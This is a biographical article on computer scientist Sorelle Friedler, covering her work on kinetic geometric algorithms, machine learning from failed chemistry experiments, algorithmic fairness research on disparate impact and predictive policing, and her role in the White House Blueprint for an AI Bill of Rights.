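# Sorelle Friedler: from computational geometry to algorithmic fairness and White House AI policy

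## Education, Google, Haverford College and the founding of FAccT

Sorelle Friedler is a professor of computer science at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and a co-founder of the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). She studies how automated decisions can discriminate and how to prevent it. In 2021 and 2022 she worked at the White House, where she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

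In her curriculum vitae, Friedler (2025) lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Swarthmore College (2004), a year teaching middle-school mathematics in Philadelphia, and then five years at the University of Maryland, which awarded her a doctorate in 2010. Her adviser there was David Mount, who works on computational geometry, the design of algorithms for points and shapes. Her doctorate was unrelated to fairness, but one student project hints at her later subject. On her graduate-school page, Friedler traces a 2008 paper on helping teachers explore patterns in grades, with "fairer student assessment" in its title, to a class she took in 2007.

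### Algorithms for points that move

An algorithm for fixed points needs to run only once. If the points are cars or phones, its answer starts to become outdated immediately, but rerunning it at every instant wastes computation because usually nothing relevant has changed. The standard solution is the kinetic data structure, which Basch, Guibas and Hershberger proposed in the 1990s. Each point has a flight plan, a formula for its future path. The program keeps a list of certificates, simple conditions such as "these two points are less than 8 units apart", which guarantee that the current answer is right as long as they all hold. When one fails, an update rule determines the repair.

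Friedler's thesis, *Geometric Algorithms for Objects in Motion* (2010), adds a second complication, outliers, which are the few stray points that can spoil an answer meant for the majority. Friedler and Mount (2010) explained in *Approximation algorithm for the kinetic robust K-center problem* that motion and outliers are awkward to handle together. Each certificate involves only a few nearby points, but identifying the outliers requires looking at the whole set.

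The k-center problem is to cover n given points with k disks of equal radius r, making r as small as possible. In the robust version, the disks have to cover at least a fraction t of the points rather than all of them. Setting t = 1 gives the ordinary problem.

An example from Friedler and Mount has 14 points in tight bunches on a line: seven near 0, 1 and 2 (four of them near 0), four near 4, 5 and 6, and three at 10. Two disks (k = 2), each centered on one of the points, need a radius of about 4 to cover all 14, because of the three points at 10. If they need to cover only 11 points, disks centered at 1 and 5 can do so with a radius of barely more than 1.

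Finding the best radius exactly is NP-hard when k can be any number, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large inputs. Friedler and Mount therefore looked for a radius provably close to the best one. They started from an algorithm for motionless points that Charikar, Mount and two colleagues had published in 2001:

1. Guess a radius r. Around each point, draw a small disk of radius r and a large disk of radius 3r.
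2. Choose the point whose small disk holds the most uncovered points, and mark everything in its large disk as covered.
3. Repeat until there are k centers. If the total falls short of tn, start again with a larger r.

A radius of 3r is large enough if the guess r is at least the optimal radius. If a disk from the best solution touches one of the chosen small disks, its farthest point is at most r + 2r = 3r from that small disk's center, so the large disk covers it completely. If it touches none of them, the small disks already hold at least as many points as it does, because each was picked for holding the most uncovered points. Either way, the algorithm covers as many points as the best solution.

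Friedler and Mount chose these 14 points because the method does badly on them. With r a little under 1, each small disk holds a single bunch. The first center goes to the four points near 0, and its large disk covers seven points. The second goes to the three points at 10, the biggest bunch left, and its large disk covers only those. Together the two large disks cover 10 points, one too few. The algorithm keeps failing until its large disks have a radius of about 3, roughly three times the best possible.

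Exact counts are impractical for moving points because they would require a certificate between every point and every candidate center. Friedler and Mount instead arranged the points in a hierarchy, adapted from work by Gao, Guibas and Nguyen, in which each level is a sparser sample of the one below, and they counted the points in disks with slightly fuzzy boundaries. The fuzziness reduces accuracy, which is why their theorem includes an ε. The algorithm finds a radius at most 3 + ε times the optimal one, where ε can be as small as the user likes if the algorithm is given more time and memory. The factor is 4 + ε if the centers may lie anywhere in space. Both guarantees assume a fixed k. For moving points without outliers, Friedler and Mount also reduced the earlier factor of 8 to 4 + ε for any k. *Topological Stability of Kinetic k-Centers* (2018) later examined how good an approximation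 can be if the solution must also be stable as the points move.

This approach was weak because it relied on flight plans, which are available for a car whose navigation system reports its route but not for a wild animal. In the rest of the thesis, Friedler worked from sensor readings alone. For example, a row of sensors along a highway might each count the cars in its own stretch of road at regular intervals. The counts soon add up to an enormous amount of data, but the cars that pass one sensor usually pass the next one a little later, so the counts from neighboring sensors contain much of the same information.

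Friedler and Mount (2015), in *A sensor-based framework for kinetic data compression*, used that redundancy to compress the data without loss. They measured compression against entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of information. For a source that emits the value x with probability p(x), entropy is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) bits, and in the long run no lossless code can use fewer bits per value. The joint entropy of correlated sensors is smaller than the sum of their separate entropies, and a good compressor can save the difference. Compressing all the sensors as a single stream would work in theory, but the number of possible combined readings multiplies with every sensor added, so in practice they would never repeat often enough for the compressor to exploit.

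So they assumed that each sensor's readings depend only on those of its m nearest neighbors. Their algorithm sorts the sensors into clusters of at most m + 1 and compresses each cluster as a unit. It leaves a buffer zone around each cluster and handles the sensors there in a later round, so the clusters within a round are independent of each other. Each round therefore needs no more bits than the best possible encoding of the whole network. The number of rounds is at most a constant c that depends only on the dimension of the space, so the total is at most c times the theoretical minimum.

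They tested this on ten hours of readings from hallway sensors in a Mitsubishi research laboratory, looking at the neighborhood of one sensor in the middle of a corridor. With m = 5, the data shrank roughly 50-fold, but most of that reduction came from ordinary compression. The clustering gave about a twofold improvement over compressing each sensor's stream separately. The thesis closes with a way to search the compressed data by place and time without unpacking it.

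### Google and Haverford

Friedler defended the thesis on July 30, 2010 and started at Google in August. She worked there as a software engineer until June 2012, in Search Infrastructure and at X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects. Two patent applications from this period name her and colleagues, one on controls for showing a device's location and one on permissions that depend on wireless network data.

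She then went to Haverford, first as a visiting assistant professor (2012), then as assistant professor (2014), associate professor (2020) and, since July 2024, Shibulal Family Professor of Computer Science. Haverford has about 1,470 students, all undergraduates, so there are no doctoral students to staff a laboratory. Her co-authors are often juniors and seniors, whom she marks with an asterisk in her publication list.

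Her teaching has shifted toward the same subjects as her research. She added a course to the curriculum, "Artificial Intelligence and Society", that covers algorithmic discrimination, the environmental harms of AI and its effects on workers. In its lab, students try out audits (systematic tests of an automated system from outside) and fair machine learning. From 2019 to 2021, she, Kathi Fisler and others held a Mozilla grant to teach the social consequences of design choices in ordinary data structures and algorithms classes, which normally leave them out.

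### The Dark Reaction Project

Friedler moved into applied machine learning through two Haverford chemists, Alexander Norquist and Joshua Schrier. In 2013 the three won a National Science Foundation grant of about $300,000 for their Dark Reaction Project. A "dark" reaction is one that a chemist tried but never published, usually because it failed. Journals mostly publish successes, and a program trained only on successes has little basis for predicting failure.

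Norquist's laboratory had a decade of such failures in its notebooks. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team built a database of nearly 4,000 reactions, mostly attempts to make templated vanadium selenites, solids of vanadium, selenium and oxygen with an organic component. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reported that the failed reactions had to be transcribed from unpublished notes. The team then trained a model to predict whether particular ingredients and conditions would produce a crystal.

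*Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, 2016) reported the result in *Nature*. The first author, Paul Raccuglia, had written his undergraduate thesis on the project with Friedler. The researchers tested the model by trying to make new compounds with amines, a type of organic ingredient, that were not in the training data. According to ChemistryViews, 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The model did about as well on amines unlike those in the training data as on closely related ones, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of similar cases.

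An 11-point lead in one family of compounds is a modest improvement over people who were already right most of the time. The team's next step may be more interesting. They turned the model's predictions into a decision tree, which a chemist can follow by answering questions such as "is sodium present?", as Fierce Biotech's *Machine learning tool mines lab notebooks for lessons from failed reactions* described. The chemists used the tree to form hypotheses about why some reactions work. This was work on interpretability, the degree to which people can understand why a model gives a particular output, and Friedler has worked on it ever since. The team also put the database online and invited other laboratories to add their own failed reactions.

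A second *Nature* paper followed in September 2019, with eight Haverford undergraduates among its 11 authors. It examined a bias that remains even when chemists record every failure, because people also choose which experiments to run. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, a more recent paper from outside the group, describes how chemists favor familiar conditions and ingredients they can easily buy, which is sensible if they want the reaction to work. The title of the 2019 paper states its conclusion, that such "anthropogenic biases" in reaction data hinder exploratory synthesis. A *Chemical & Engineering News* headline, which Friedler lists among her press coverage, described the effect on machine learning: "Algorithm performance suffers when humans choose how to train it."

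The three colleagues then moved on to perovskites, another family of crystals, with a $7.4 million grant from the US defense research agency DARPA that ran from 2018 to 2023. They worked on software for automated experiments and on models for choosing which experiment to run next. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a recent review, still lists the systematic absence of failed attempts among the main obstacles to machine learning in chemistry.

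### From FAT/ML to FAccT

While the chemistry project was under way, Friedler had started asking how skewed data affects people. The question was related to her work in geometry. A spreadsheet with 250 columns is a set of points in 250-dimensional space, and much of her research involved spaces of that kind, according to Haverford College's *Office Hour*, a magazine notice from 2015. If the rows are job applicants or borrowers, questions about the points become questions about who gets hired or gets a loan.

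Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions can treat groups or individuals unjustly, and of how to measure and reduce that injustice. The injustice can be unintended, as in an example Friedler gives in Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Awarded National Science Foundation Grant*. Many people get jobs through a parent's friend or a fellow graduate, and people tend to know others who are demographically like themselves. News of an opening can therefore circulate within one group and never reach equally qualified people in another. A researcher in the field would try to measure how unequal the access is and then find changes to the network that would even it out.

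In 2014, researchers had almost nowhere to publish work on algorithmic fairness. They met at a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), where Friedler and her co-authors presented a paper on disparate impact that December. She co-organized the next three workshops, from 2015 to 2017, and co-chaired the program committee, which selects the papers, in 2015 and 2016.

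Careers in computer science depend more on papers in reviewed conference proceedings than on workshop presentations. The first full conference, then called FAT* and later renamed FAccT, took place in 2018. Friedler was one of its founders and co-chaired its program committee. The 2018 proceedings included an expanded version of a predictive policing study that she and four colleagues had presented at the workshop in August 2017.

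Friedler sat on FAccT's executive committee from 2018 to 2020 and rejoined in 2025, although several online biographies still describe her as a former member. According to figures she lists with her papers, the conference accepted 24% of submissions in 2018, 25% in 2023 and 18% in 2024.

Friedler began moving toward policy between the first workshops and the conference. From September 2015 to September 2016 she was a fellow at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, with $10,000 for a project titled "Preventing Discrimination in Machine Learning: from theory to law and policy". Much of this work involved explaining research to lawyers and regulators. In April 2016, she and three co-authors presented "Hiring by Algorithm", a version of the disparate impact research for lawyers, at a Yale Law School conference. The same year she spoke about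 biased data at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. She remained an affiliate of the institute until July 2021, when she took up her post at the White House.

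## Research on discrimination by algorithms

Between 2014 and 2019, Friedler co-wrote four papers, the first of which presents a method for removing discrimination from data and the last a critique of such methods. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, co-wrote all four, and Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona worked on three.

### Testing data for disparate impact

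In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped a power company from choosing workers by intelligence test scores and high school diplomas. The requirements did not mention race but closely tracked it. The case led to the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it selects one protected group at a much lower rate than another. To spot disparate impact, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, adopted the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

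Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this four-fifths rule into a formula. (The other authors were John Moeller, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian.) A data set has disparate impact if

Pr(selected | minority group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

An employer that selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, well below the limit.

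Outsiders often cannot inspect a decision-making program because its owner keeps it secret. Feldman and colleagues therefore examined the data that go into it. A program that does not receive an applicant's sex can still discriminate by sex, but only if the other information reveals it. They tested for this by trying to predict the protected attribute, such as sex, from the rest of the data. They measured success by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rate on men and the error rate on women. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does always guessing the larger group, even though the latter can have high ordinary accuracy.

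In the example, someone who knows only the employer's decisions could guess that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guess would be wrong for 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so the balanced error rate is 0.35.

The paper's main theorem links this error to the four-fifths rule. If β is the women's selection rate and m is the men's, the same guess has a balanced error rate of (1 + β − m)/2. At the limit of the rule, m = β/0.8, so the error is 1/2 − β/8. Any larger disparity makes the guess more accurate. With β = 0.3, the error at the limit is 0.4625, far above the employer's 0.35. Conversely, anyone who can predict sex well enough can build a discriminatory rule by selecting whoever the predictor labels a man.

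So if the best predictor's error exceeds the threshold, no program that uses these data and selects at least that share of women can violate the four-fifths rule. In practice, nobody can be sure they have found the best predictor. The guarantee also weakens when few women are selected. At a selection rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.49875, which is almost impossible to tell from chance. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many women and hiring hardly any.

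### Repairing the data

The second half of the paper describes how to alter data that fail the test. For each numerical attribute, the repair does the following:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the value that each group has at that rank.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values, which for two groups is the midpoint.

Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with invented SAT scores. The women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and the men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. After the repair, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so sex can no longer be predicted from the score. The order within each group stays the same, so a college can still pick the strongest women and men. A partial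 repair moves each score only part of the way, so at half strength the man with 500 would get 562.5.

Repairing attributes one at a time can still leave a combination that reveals a person's sex, for example if two scores rise together among men but not among women. The method also requires ordered values, so the researchers discarded unordered attributes.

They tested the repair on three data sets: 118 firefighters who took the promotion exams at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case; 1,000 German credit records, with age as the protected attribute; and 48,842 American records labeled by whether the person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. All three started below 0.8, and the repair could bring all three above it. Full repair reduced accuracy, measured as one minus the balanced error rate, from about 74% to 72% on the income data but from about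 72% to 50%, the level of random guessing, on the credit data. Repairing the income data for race and sex together reduced accuracy about as much as repairing it only for whichever of the two lowered it more.

These figures are hard to interpret because the "correct" answers may reflect past discrimination, so some of the lost accuracy may have been accuracy at reproducing it. Correcting a disparate impact can also amount to intentional discrimination under *Ricci*, in which the Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out exam results because of a racial gap. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged the circularity but did not resolve it, and their repair requires each person's group to calculate the new score.

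### Two assumptions about the world

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued that researchers on algorithmic fairness had been making unstated assumptions about questions that data cannot settle. One such question is whether the credit data lost real information about who repays loans, or only prejudice. The answer depends on how the data came to differ from reality.

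They described a decision in terms of three spaces, each a collection of points with distances between them. The construct space holds the qualities that ought to determine the decision, such as an applicant's grit. The observed space holds what someone can measure, such as a score on a grit questionnaire. The decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission or a prediction of college performance. A 2021 revision separated ideal decisions from observed ones, making four spaces. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives creditworthiness as an example of an ideal decision and loan default as its measurable proxy.

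Nobody can observe the construct space, so every method has to assume something about it. The paper defines two such assumptions:

- **What you see is what you get.** Distances between people in the observed space match those in the construct space, up to a small error.
- **We're all equal.** In the construct space, all groups have nearly the same distribution, although individuals within each group differ.

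For college admissions, the argument that these call for different methods goes like this:

1. A fair college gives similar decisions to applicants who are similar in the qualities that matter.
2. The college cannot see those qualities. It has only scores and grades.
3. If what you see is what you get, similar records mean similar qualities, so the college should treat similar records alike. Forcing groups to have equal outcomes would be unfair wherever their qualities differ.
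4. If the measurements treat groups differently, similar records no longer mean similar qualities. Friedler and colleagues cited research that some SAT verbal questions worked differently for Black test-takers. A college that treats similar records alike then carries the distortion into its decisions.
5. To undo the distortion, the college would need to know how much the groups really differ, which it cannot observe. If it assumes that they are all equal, the whole gap is distortion, and equal outcomes remove it.
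6. Each method therefore works under one assumption and fails under the other, except in the special case where both assumptions are true.

Suppose a college has 80 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 from the first group and 30 from the second pass its entrance test. If the college trusts the test, it admits those 80. If it assumes the groups are equally qualified, it admits the top 40 from each, rejecting ten who passed and accepting ten who failed. Those 20 decisions are mistakes if the test was accurate, but trusting the test is the mistake if it was biased and 40 applicants in each group were really qualified. The college cannot tell from the scores which is true, because they are the same in both cases.

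The equality assumption can be a factual belief or a decision about how to treat people, and the mathematics is the same either way. A college, for example, might accept that groups differ at age 18 but attribute the difference to their schools and neighborhoods, and decide that it should not count against anyone.

The other assumption guarantees less than it may seem to. A prediction on a continuous scale can satisfy Friedler and colleagues' definition of fairness, but they proved that a yes-or-no decision cannot strictly do so, because two nearly identical applicants can end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

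Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, objected that neither assumption is likely to be true in practice. They proposed a scale between the two, where α is the share of the observed gap between groups that is real, from 0 (the groups are equal) to 1 (the gap is entirely real). The gap in decisions should be at most α times the gap in the data. In the example, the groups' pass rates differ by 20 percentage points, so α = 0.5 would allow a gap of 10 points, such as 45 admissions from one group and 35 from the other.

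They also calculated how much a wrong assumption limits accuracy. If the true gap between the two groups is d, a method that forces equal outcomes can have an average accuracy of at most 1 − d/2 across the groups. For a true gap of 20 percentage points, the limit is 90%, which matches the 20 mistakes among 200 applicants.

This is an improvement, because a college no longer has to choose between two extremes. But α, like the construct space, can't be observed, so somebody still has to choose its value and defend the choice. The 2016 paper's central argument, that designers must state their assumptions about the world, still holds despite the objection.

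### Feedback in predictive policing

In predictive policing, a program's decisions determine what data it receives next. The program sends officers to the areas where it predicts crime, the officers record the crimes they find there, and those records feed the next prediction. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for drug crime in Oakland and found that the commercial program PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods. Danielle Ensign, Friedler, Scott Neville, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out to explain why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), which appeared at the first FAccT conference in 2018.

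Their model has one officer, two neighborhoods and an urn of colored balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B, in proportion to past crime records.
2. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that neighborhood and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds another ball of the same color. The chance of this is the neighborhood's true crime rate.

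Suppose the two crime rates are equal. The program should learn to divide patrols evenly, but it doesn't. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90 to 10. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls because police used to patrol A more heavily, the long-run split will probably be near 60 to 40. More patrols in A produce more records from A, which seem to confirm that A has more crime.

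If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols going to the neighborhood with the higher rate approaches 100% in the long run. With rates of 10% and 11%, that share should be about 52%. When the rates are this similar, however, the urn approaches its limit extremely slowly. Starting from 100 balls of each color, it would need trillions of recorded crimes to reach a nine-to-one split. In such cases, the persistence of old patterns is probably the more practical worry.

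The drift is faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Using Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one neighborhood and 379 in another. Based on estimated drug use, the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but its simulated share approached 100%.

That result assumes that the program learns only from crimes that officers discover. Real systems also use reports from residents, which do not depend on where the police are. When Ensign and colleagues gave both sources equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split, but the error was much smaller. Under their formula, the first neighborhood gets about 60% of patrols, three percentage points too many. This generously assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

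Under the proposed correction, when an officer discovers a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other color. If A gets 90% of patrols, the program discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If both neighborhoods have a crime rate of 10%, officers would find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B over 1,000 days, and the program would keep about nine from each. In general, if p is the share of patrols in A, the chance of recording a crime in either neighborhood is p(1 − p) times its crime rate, so the records reflect the true ratio of the crime rates.

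The correction filters only the inputs, so a police department could apply it without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected predictions swung widely and did not settle on the right rates, while the corrected ones fluctuated around those rates but were still very noisy.

It corrects for where police go but not for how they act there, so if officers record a larger share of the crime they see in one neighborhood than in another, the program will learn the biased rates. In the 2016 paper's terms, the researchers still assumed that "what you see is what you get" on any given visit. They acknowledged that crime data are skewed by such biases and that their solution might fail as a result.

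### Five traps

In 2019 Friedler and Venkatasubramanian joined the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two social researchers, danah boyd and Janet Vertesi, in a critique of their own field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which also appeared at FAccT, argued that fairness belongs to whole social systems, such as courts and workplaces, and that computer scientists go wrong when they treat it as a property of software. They named five traps:

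- **Framing:** modeling the software but not the people around it, such as a judge who ignores a risk score.
- **Portability:** moving a tool built for one social setting into another where its assumptions fail.
- **Formalism:** treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political debate.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people who use it.
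- **Solutionism:** overlooking that the best solution may not involve technology.

Selbst and colleagues cited the disparate impact paper in describing the first three traps, although they said they were criticizing the field's general approach and not individual papers.

The problem of formalism is most serious for the claim to "certify" data as free of disparate impact. In court, a gap in selection rates is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job, and the other side can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argued in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The ratio of selection rates is also unreliable in small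 samples. An employer that selects four of five men and three of five women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule, although selecting one more woman would make the rates equal.

They also noticed that the formula compares each group with the majority, while the original rule compares it with the group that has the highest rate, so the two differ when a minority group does best. Feldman and colleagues had already mentioned the business defense and the lack of a significance test, so some of the blame belongs to the developers of popular fairness software who later adopted the formula without these caveats.

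The repair works with any classifier and any ordered data, which was presented as one of its advantages, but this portability is a problem because the repair assumes that groups are equal. That may be reasonable for a biased exam, but a lender would need a separate argument that borrowers under and over 25 are equally likely to repay. Accuracy fell sharply on the German credit data, which shows how much can depend on this assumption. Framing is also a problem, since a repaired score guarantees little if a hiring manager overrides it in a biased way.

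*Griggs* illustrates the solutionism trap. The remedy was to stop using the tests, and a method that begins by adjusting test scores leaves out this option. Selbst and colleagues recommended going through the traps in reverse order, so that designers ask whether to build anything before they ask how. The repair's ripple effect is harder to judge because it depends on how employers and applicants would respond.

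None of this affects the mathematics. The part of the paper on detection holds up better than the part on repair, because a warning that data reveal race or sex is useful even if it is not conclusive. Yeom and Tschantz took a similar view of fairness measures in general. They treated a failed test as a reason to investigate, and declined to offer an algorithm to remove the disparity because that would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

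### Later use of these ideas

Recent researchers have adopted the framework of spaces more readily than the four-fifths formula. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses both the construct space and the assumption that groups are equal within it. Its method estimates what people's features would have been if protected attributes had not affected them, and makes decisions from those estimates. Like earlier work, it repairs data, but it adds an explicit causal account of how the data became biased. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses the spaces to explain single decisions. Because the same aptitude can show up differently in the records of men and women, its standard of fairness requires equivalent treatment for people with equal aptitude, even when their records differ.

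*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) rejects equal selection rates as a measure of equal treatment and proposes a different metric. If members of one group are more likely to achieve the predicted outcome, equalizing selection rates can require favoring individuals from the other group. Friedler and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about methods that equalize groups that actually differ.

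## White House service and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Friedler worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from July 2021 to December 2022 as Assistant Director for Data and Democracy, on leave from Haverford. OSTP, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and technology and coordinates related policy across federal agencies. It cannot make laws or issue regulations.

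Friedler was the first person to hold her title at OSTP. She joined a team that Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, had formed to bring social science into federal science policy. In Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Friedler said she had spent years studying how algorithms can do harm and how audits can detect and prevent it. She wanted to use that knowledge to inform policy, and later to bring what she learned back to the college.

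Friedler's CV lists 2021 to 2022 grants of $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation for "OSTP Data and Democracy Support", but does not itemize what the money paid for.

### A year of consultation

On October 8, 2021, Nelson and OSTP's director, Eric Lander, published an op-ed in *Wired* titled *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. They recalled that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and argued that people now needed similar protection from powerful technologies. They asked to hear from anyone with experience of such technologies, including workers whose employers tracked their fatigue and teachers whose software supposedly spotted inattentive students.

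OSTP also issued a request for information on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, and received 130 responses. It held two listening sessions, which drew about 300 people, and six public panels, each with an outside partner. Friedler opened the panel on AI and democratic values, where the speakers discussed explainable and non-discriminatory design. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, her frequent co-author, opened the panels on criminal justice and social welfare. He had joined OSTP in May 2021 and was its Assistant Director for Science and Justice. The speakers on criminal justice included Kristian Lum, whose simulation of policing in Oakland he and Friedler had set out to explain in 2017.

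The work inside the government was slower. Venkatasubramanian told Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the staff tried out draft ideas on federal agencies as they worked, and that it took time to make everyone comfortable with the text. He left in August 2022, two months before the Blueprint came out.

OSTP published the Blueprint on October 4, 2022. Nelson led the team and signed the statement announcing the Blueprint with Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer, the chief of staff of Nelson's division. The document names no individual authors, but Friedler's biography at Tech Policy Press describes her as a co-author.

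### Five principles

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five protections and illustrates each with cases in which something went wrong:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterward. Hundreds of hospitals used a model to predict sepsis that performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.
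- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts based on race, sex, disability or other traits that the law protects. This covers disparate impact as well as direct discrimination.
- **Data privacy.** Organizations should collect only the data they need and ask permission in plain language. They should not continuously monitor people at school, at work or at home where this is likely to limit their rights.
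- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when a system affects them, and why it produced its result. One older client with disabilities lost home care, and only in court did the client's lawyer learn that the state had adopted a new algorithm.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can correct mistakes. A patient went without pain medication because hospital software had confused her records with her dog's, and her doctors were afraid to override it.

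The Blueprint covers automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. An automated system is one that uses computation for purposes such as making or aiding decisions. Credit scoring, tenant screening, content moderation and software that detects cheating in exams qualify, but web hosting and data storage do not. Coverage does not depend on the technology a system uses, and the protections should be proportionate to the possible harm.

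Most of the document's 73 pages are a technical companion, a handbook for putting the principles into practice. For each principle, it explains the problem, lists what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of laws, agencies or companies that already do something similar.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Among the cases of discrimination is a hiring tool that learned from a company's existing employees, who were mostly men. It then marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The Blueprint's endnote cites a Reuters report on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. If a company had followed the technical companion with such a tool, it would have taken roughly these steps:

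1. During the design, review the data and their history for possible harm to women and other groups. A mostly male workforce would have been an early warning.
2. Use data that represent the people the tool will judge. Past employees were a poor match for the applicants.
3. Look for proxies, which are attributes that correlate strongly with a protected trait. "Women's" is an obvious one. The company should remove it, or at least make sure that it does not carry undue weight.
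4. Check that people with disabilities can use the system.
5. Compare results across groups using several measures, including accuracy for each group and calibration (whether a given score means the same thing for everyone). Record any disparity, along with the justification for using the tool anyway.
6. Try other models and other inputs, and choose the version with the least adverse impact. If a serious gap remains, reconsider using the tool at all.
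7. Keep testing after launch, and go back to the earlier hiring procedure if the tool develops a problem that the company cannot fix.
8. Let outsiders evaluate the tool, and where possible publish a plain-language assessment that includes any remaining disparities.

Some of this resembles Friedler and Venkatasubramanian's earlier joint research. The search for proxies has the same purpose as their 2014 test for disparate impact, but a company that checks words one at a time would catch "women's" and could miss a combination of words that acts as a proxy. In the sixth step, OSTP also wanted developers to ask whether the tool predicts the right thing. This tool rewarded resemblance to past employees, which is different from being good at the job. The option of dropping the tool addresses the "solutionism" trap in the 2019 critique.

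The steps include no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule. This is defensible given the trouble with that rule, but it leaves the company to judge which disparities it can justify, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had complied.

### Friedler's defense of the Blueprint

On December 5, 2022, in her last month at OSTP, Friedler presented the Blueprint at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The transcript, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), includes her replies to three outside experts.

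Her main argument, drawn from product safety, was that protections should be in place before anyone was harmed, so that people would not have to wait for a lawsuit. As a former software engineer, she pointed out that testing and monitoring were already standard in the industry. She wanted to see more testing for disparities between groups and more planning for failure, so that a person who thought a decision was wrong would have someone to call. She admitted that some of this was "tricky" to do well. OSTP had kept meeting with companies since October, partly to find methods that others could copy. She thought that trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage.

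Asked about privacy, Friedler explained that AI can infer things about people who are not in the data from what their friends post or where they live. This was one reason the Blueprint covers harm to communities as well as individuals.

She did not claim the principles were new. Many companies and institutions had published similar ones, and she hoped OSTP had added practical detail and the weight of the White House. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow on the panel, thought the White House's weight mattered a good deal. He said the Trump administration had issued two executive orders on AI, but the federal government had never before broadly set out the technology's risks to civil rights.

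### No legal force

A disclaimer on the document's second page states that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called the Blueprint a step back from what the White House first proposed. Engler told Hendrix that the title was probably a communications error, since an advisory paper will disappoint readers who expect a bill of rights.

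Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described at Brookings how this affects a defendant. Police run a photo through facial recognition and put the match in a photo lineup, where a witness picks out the defendant. Prosecutors do not use the facial recognition result at trial, so the defendant's lawyer has no chance to challenge it, and the Blueprint cannot create that chance as a statute could.

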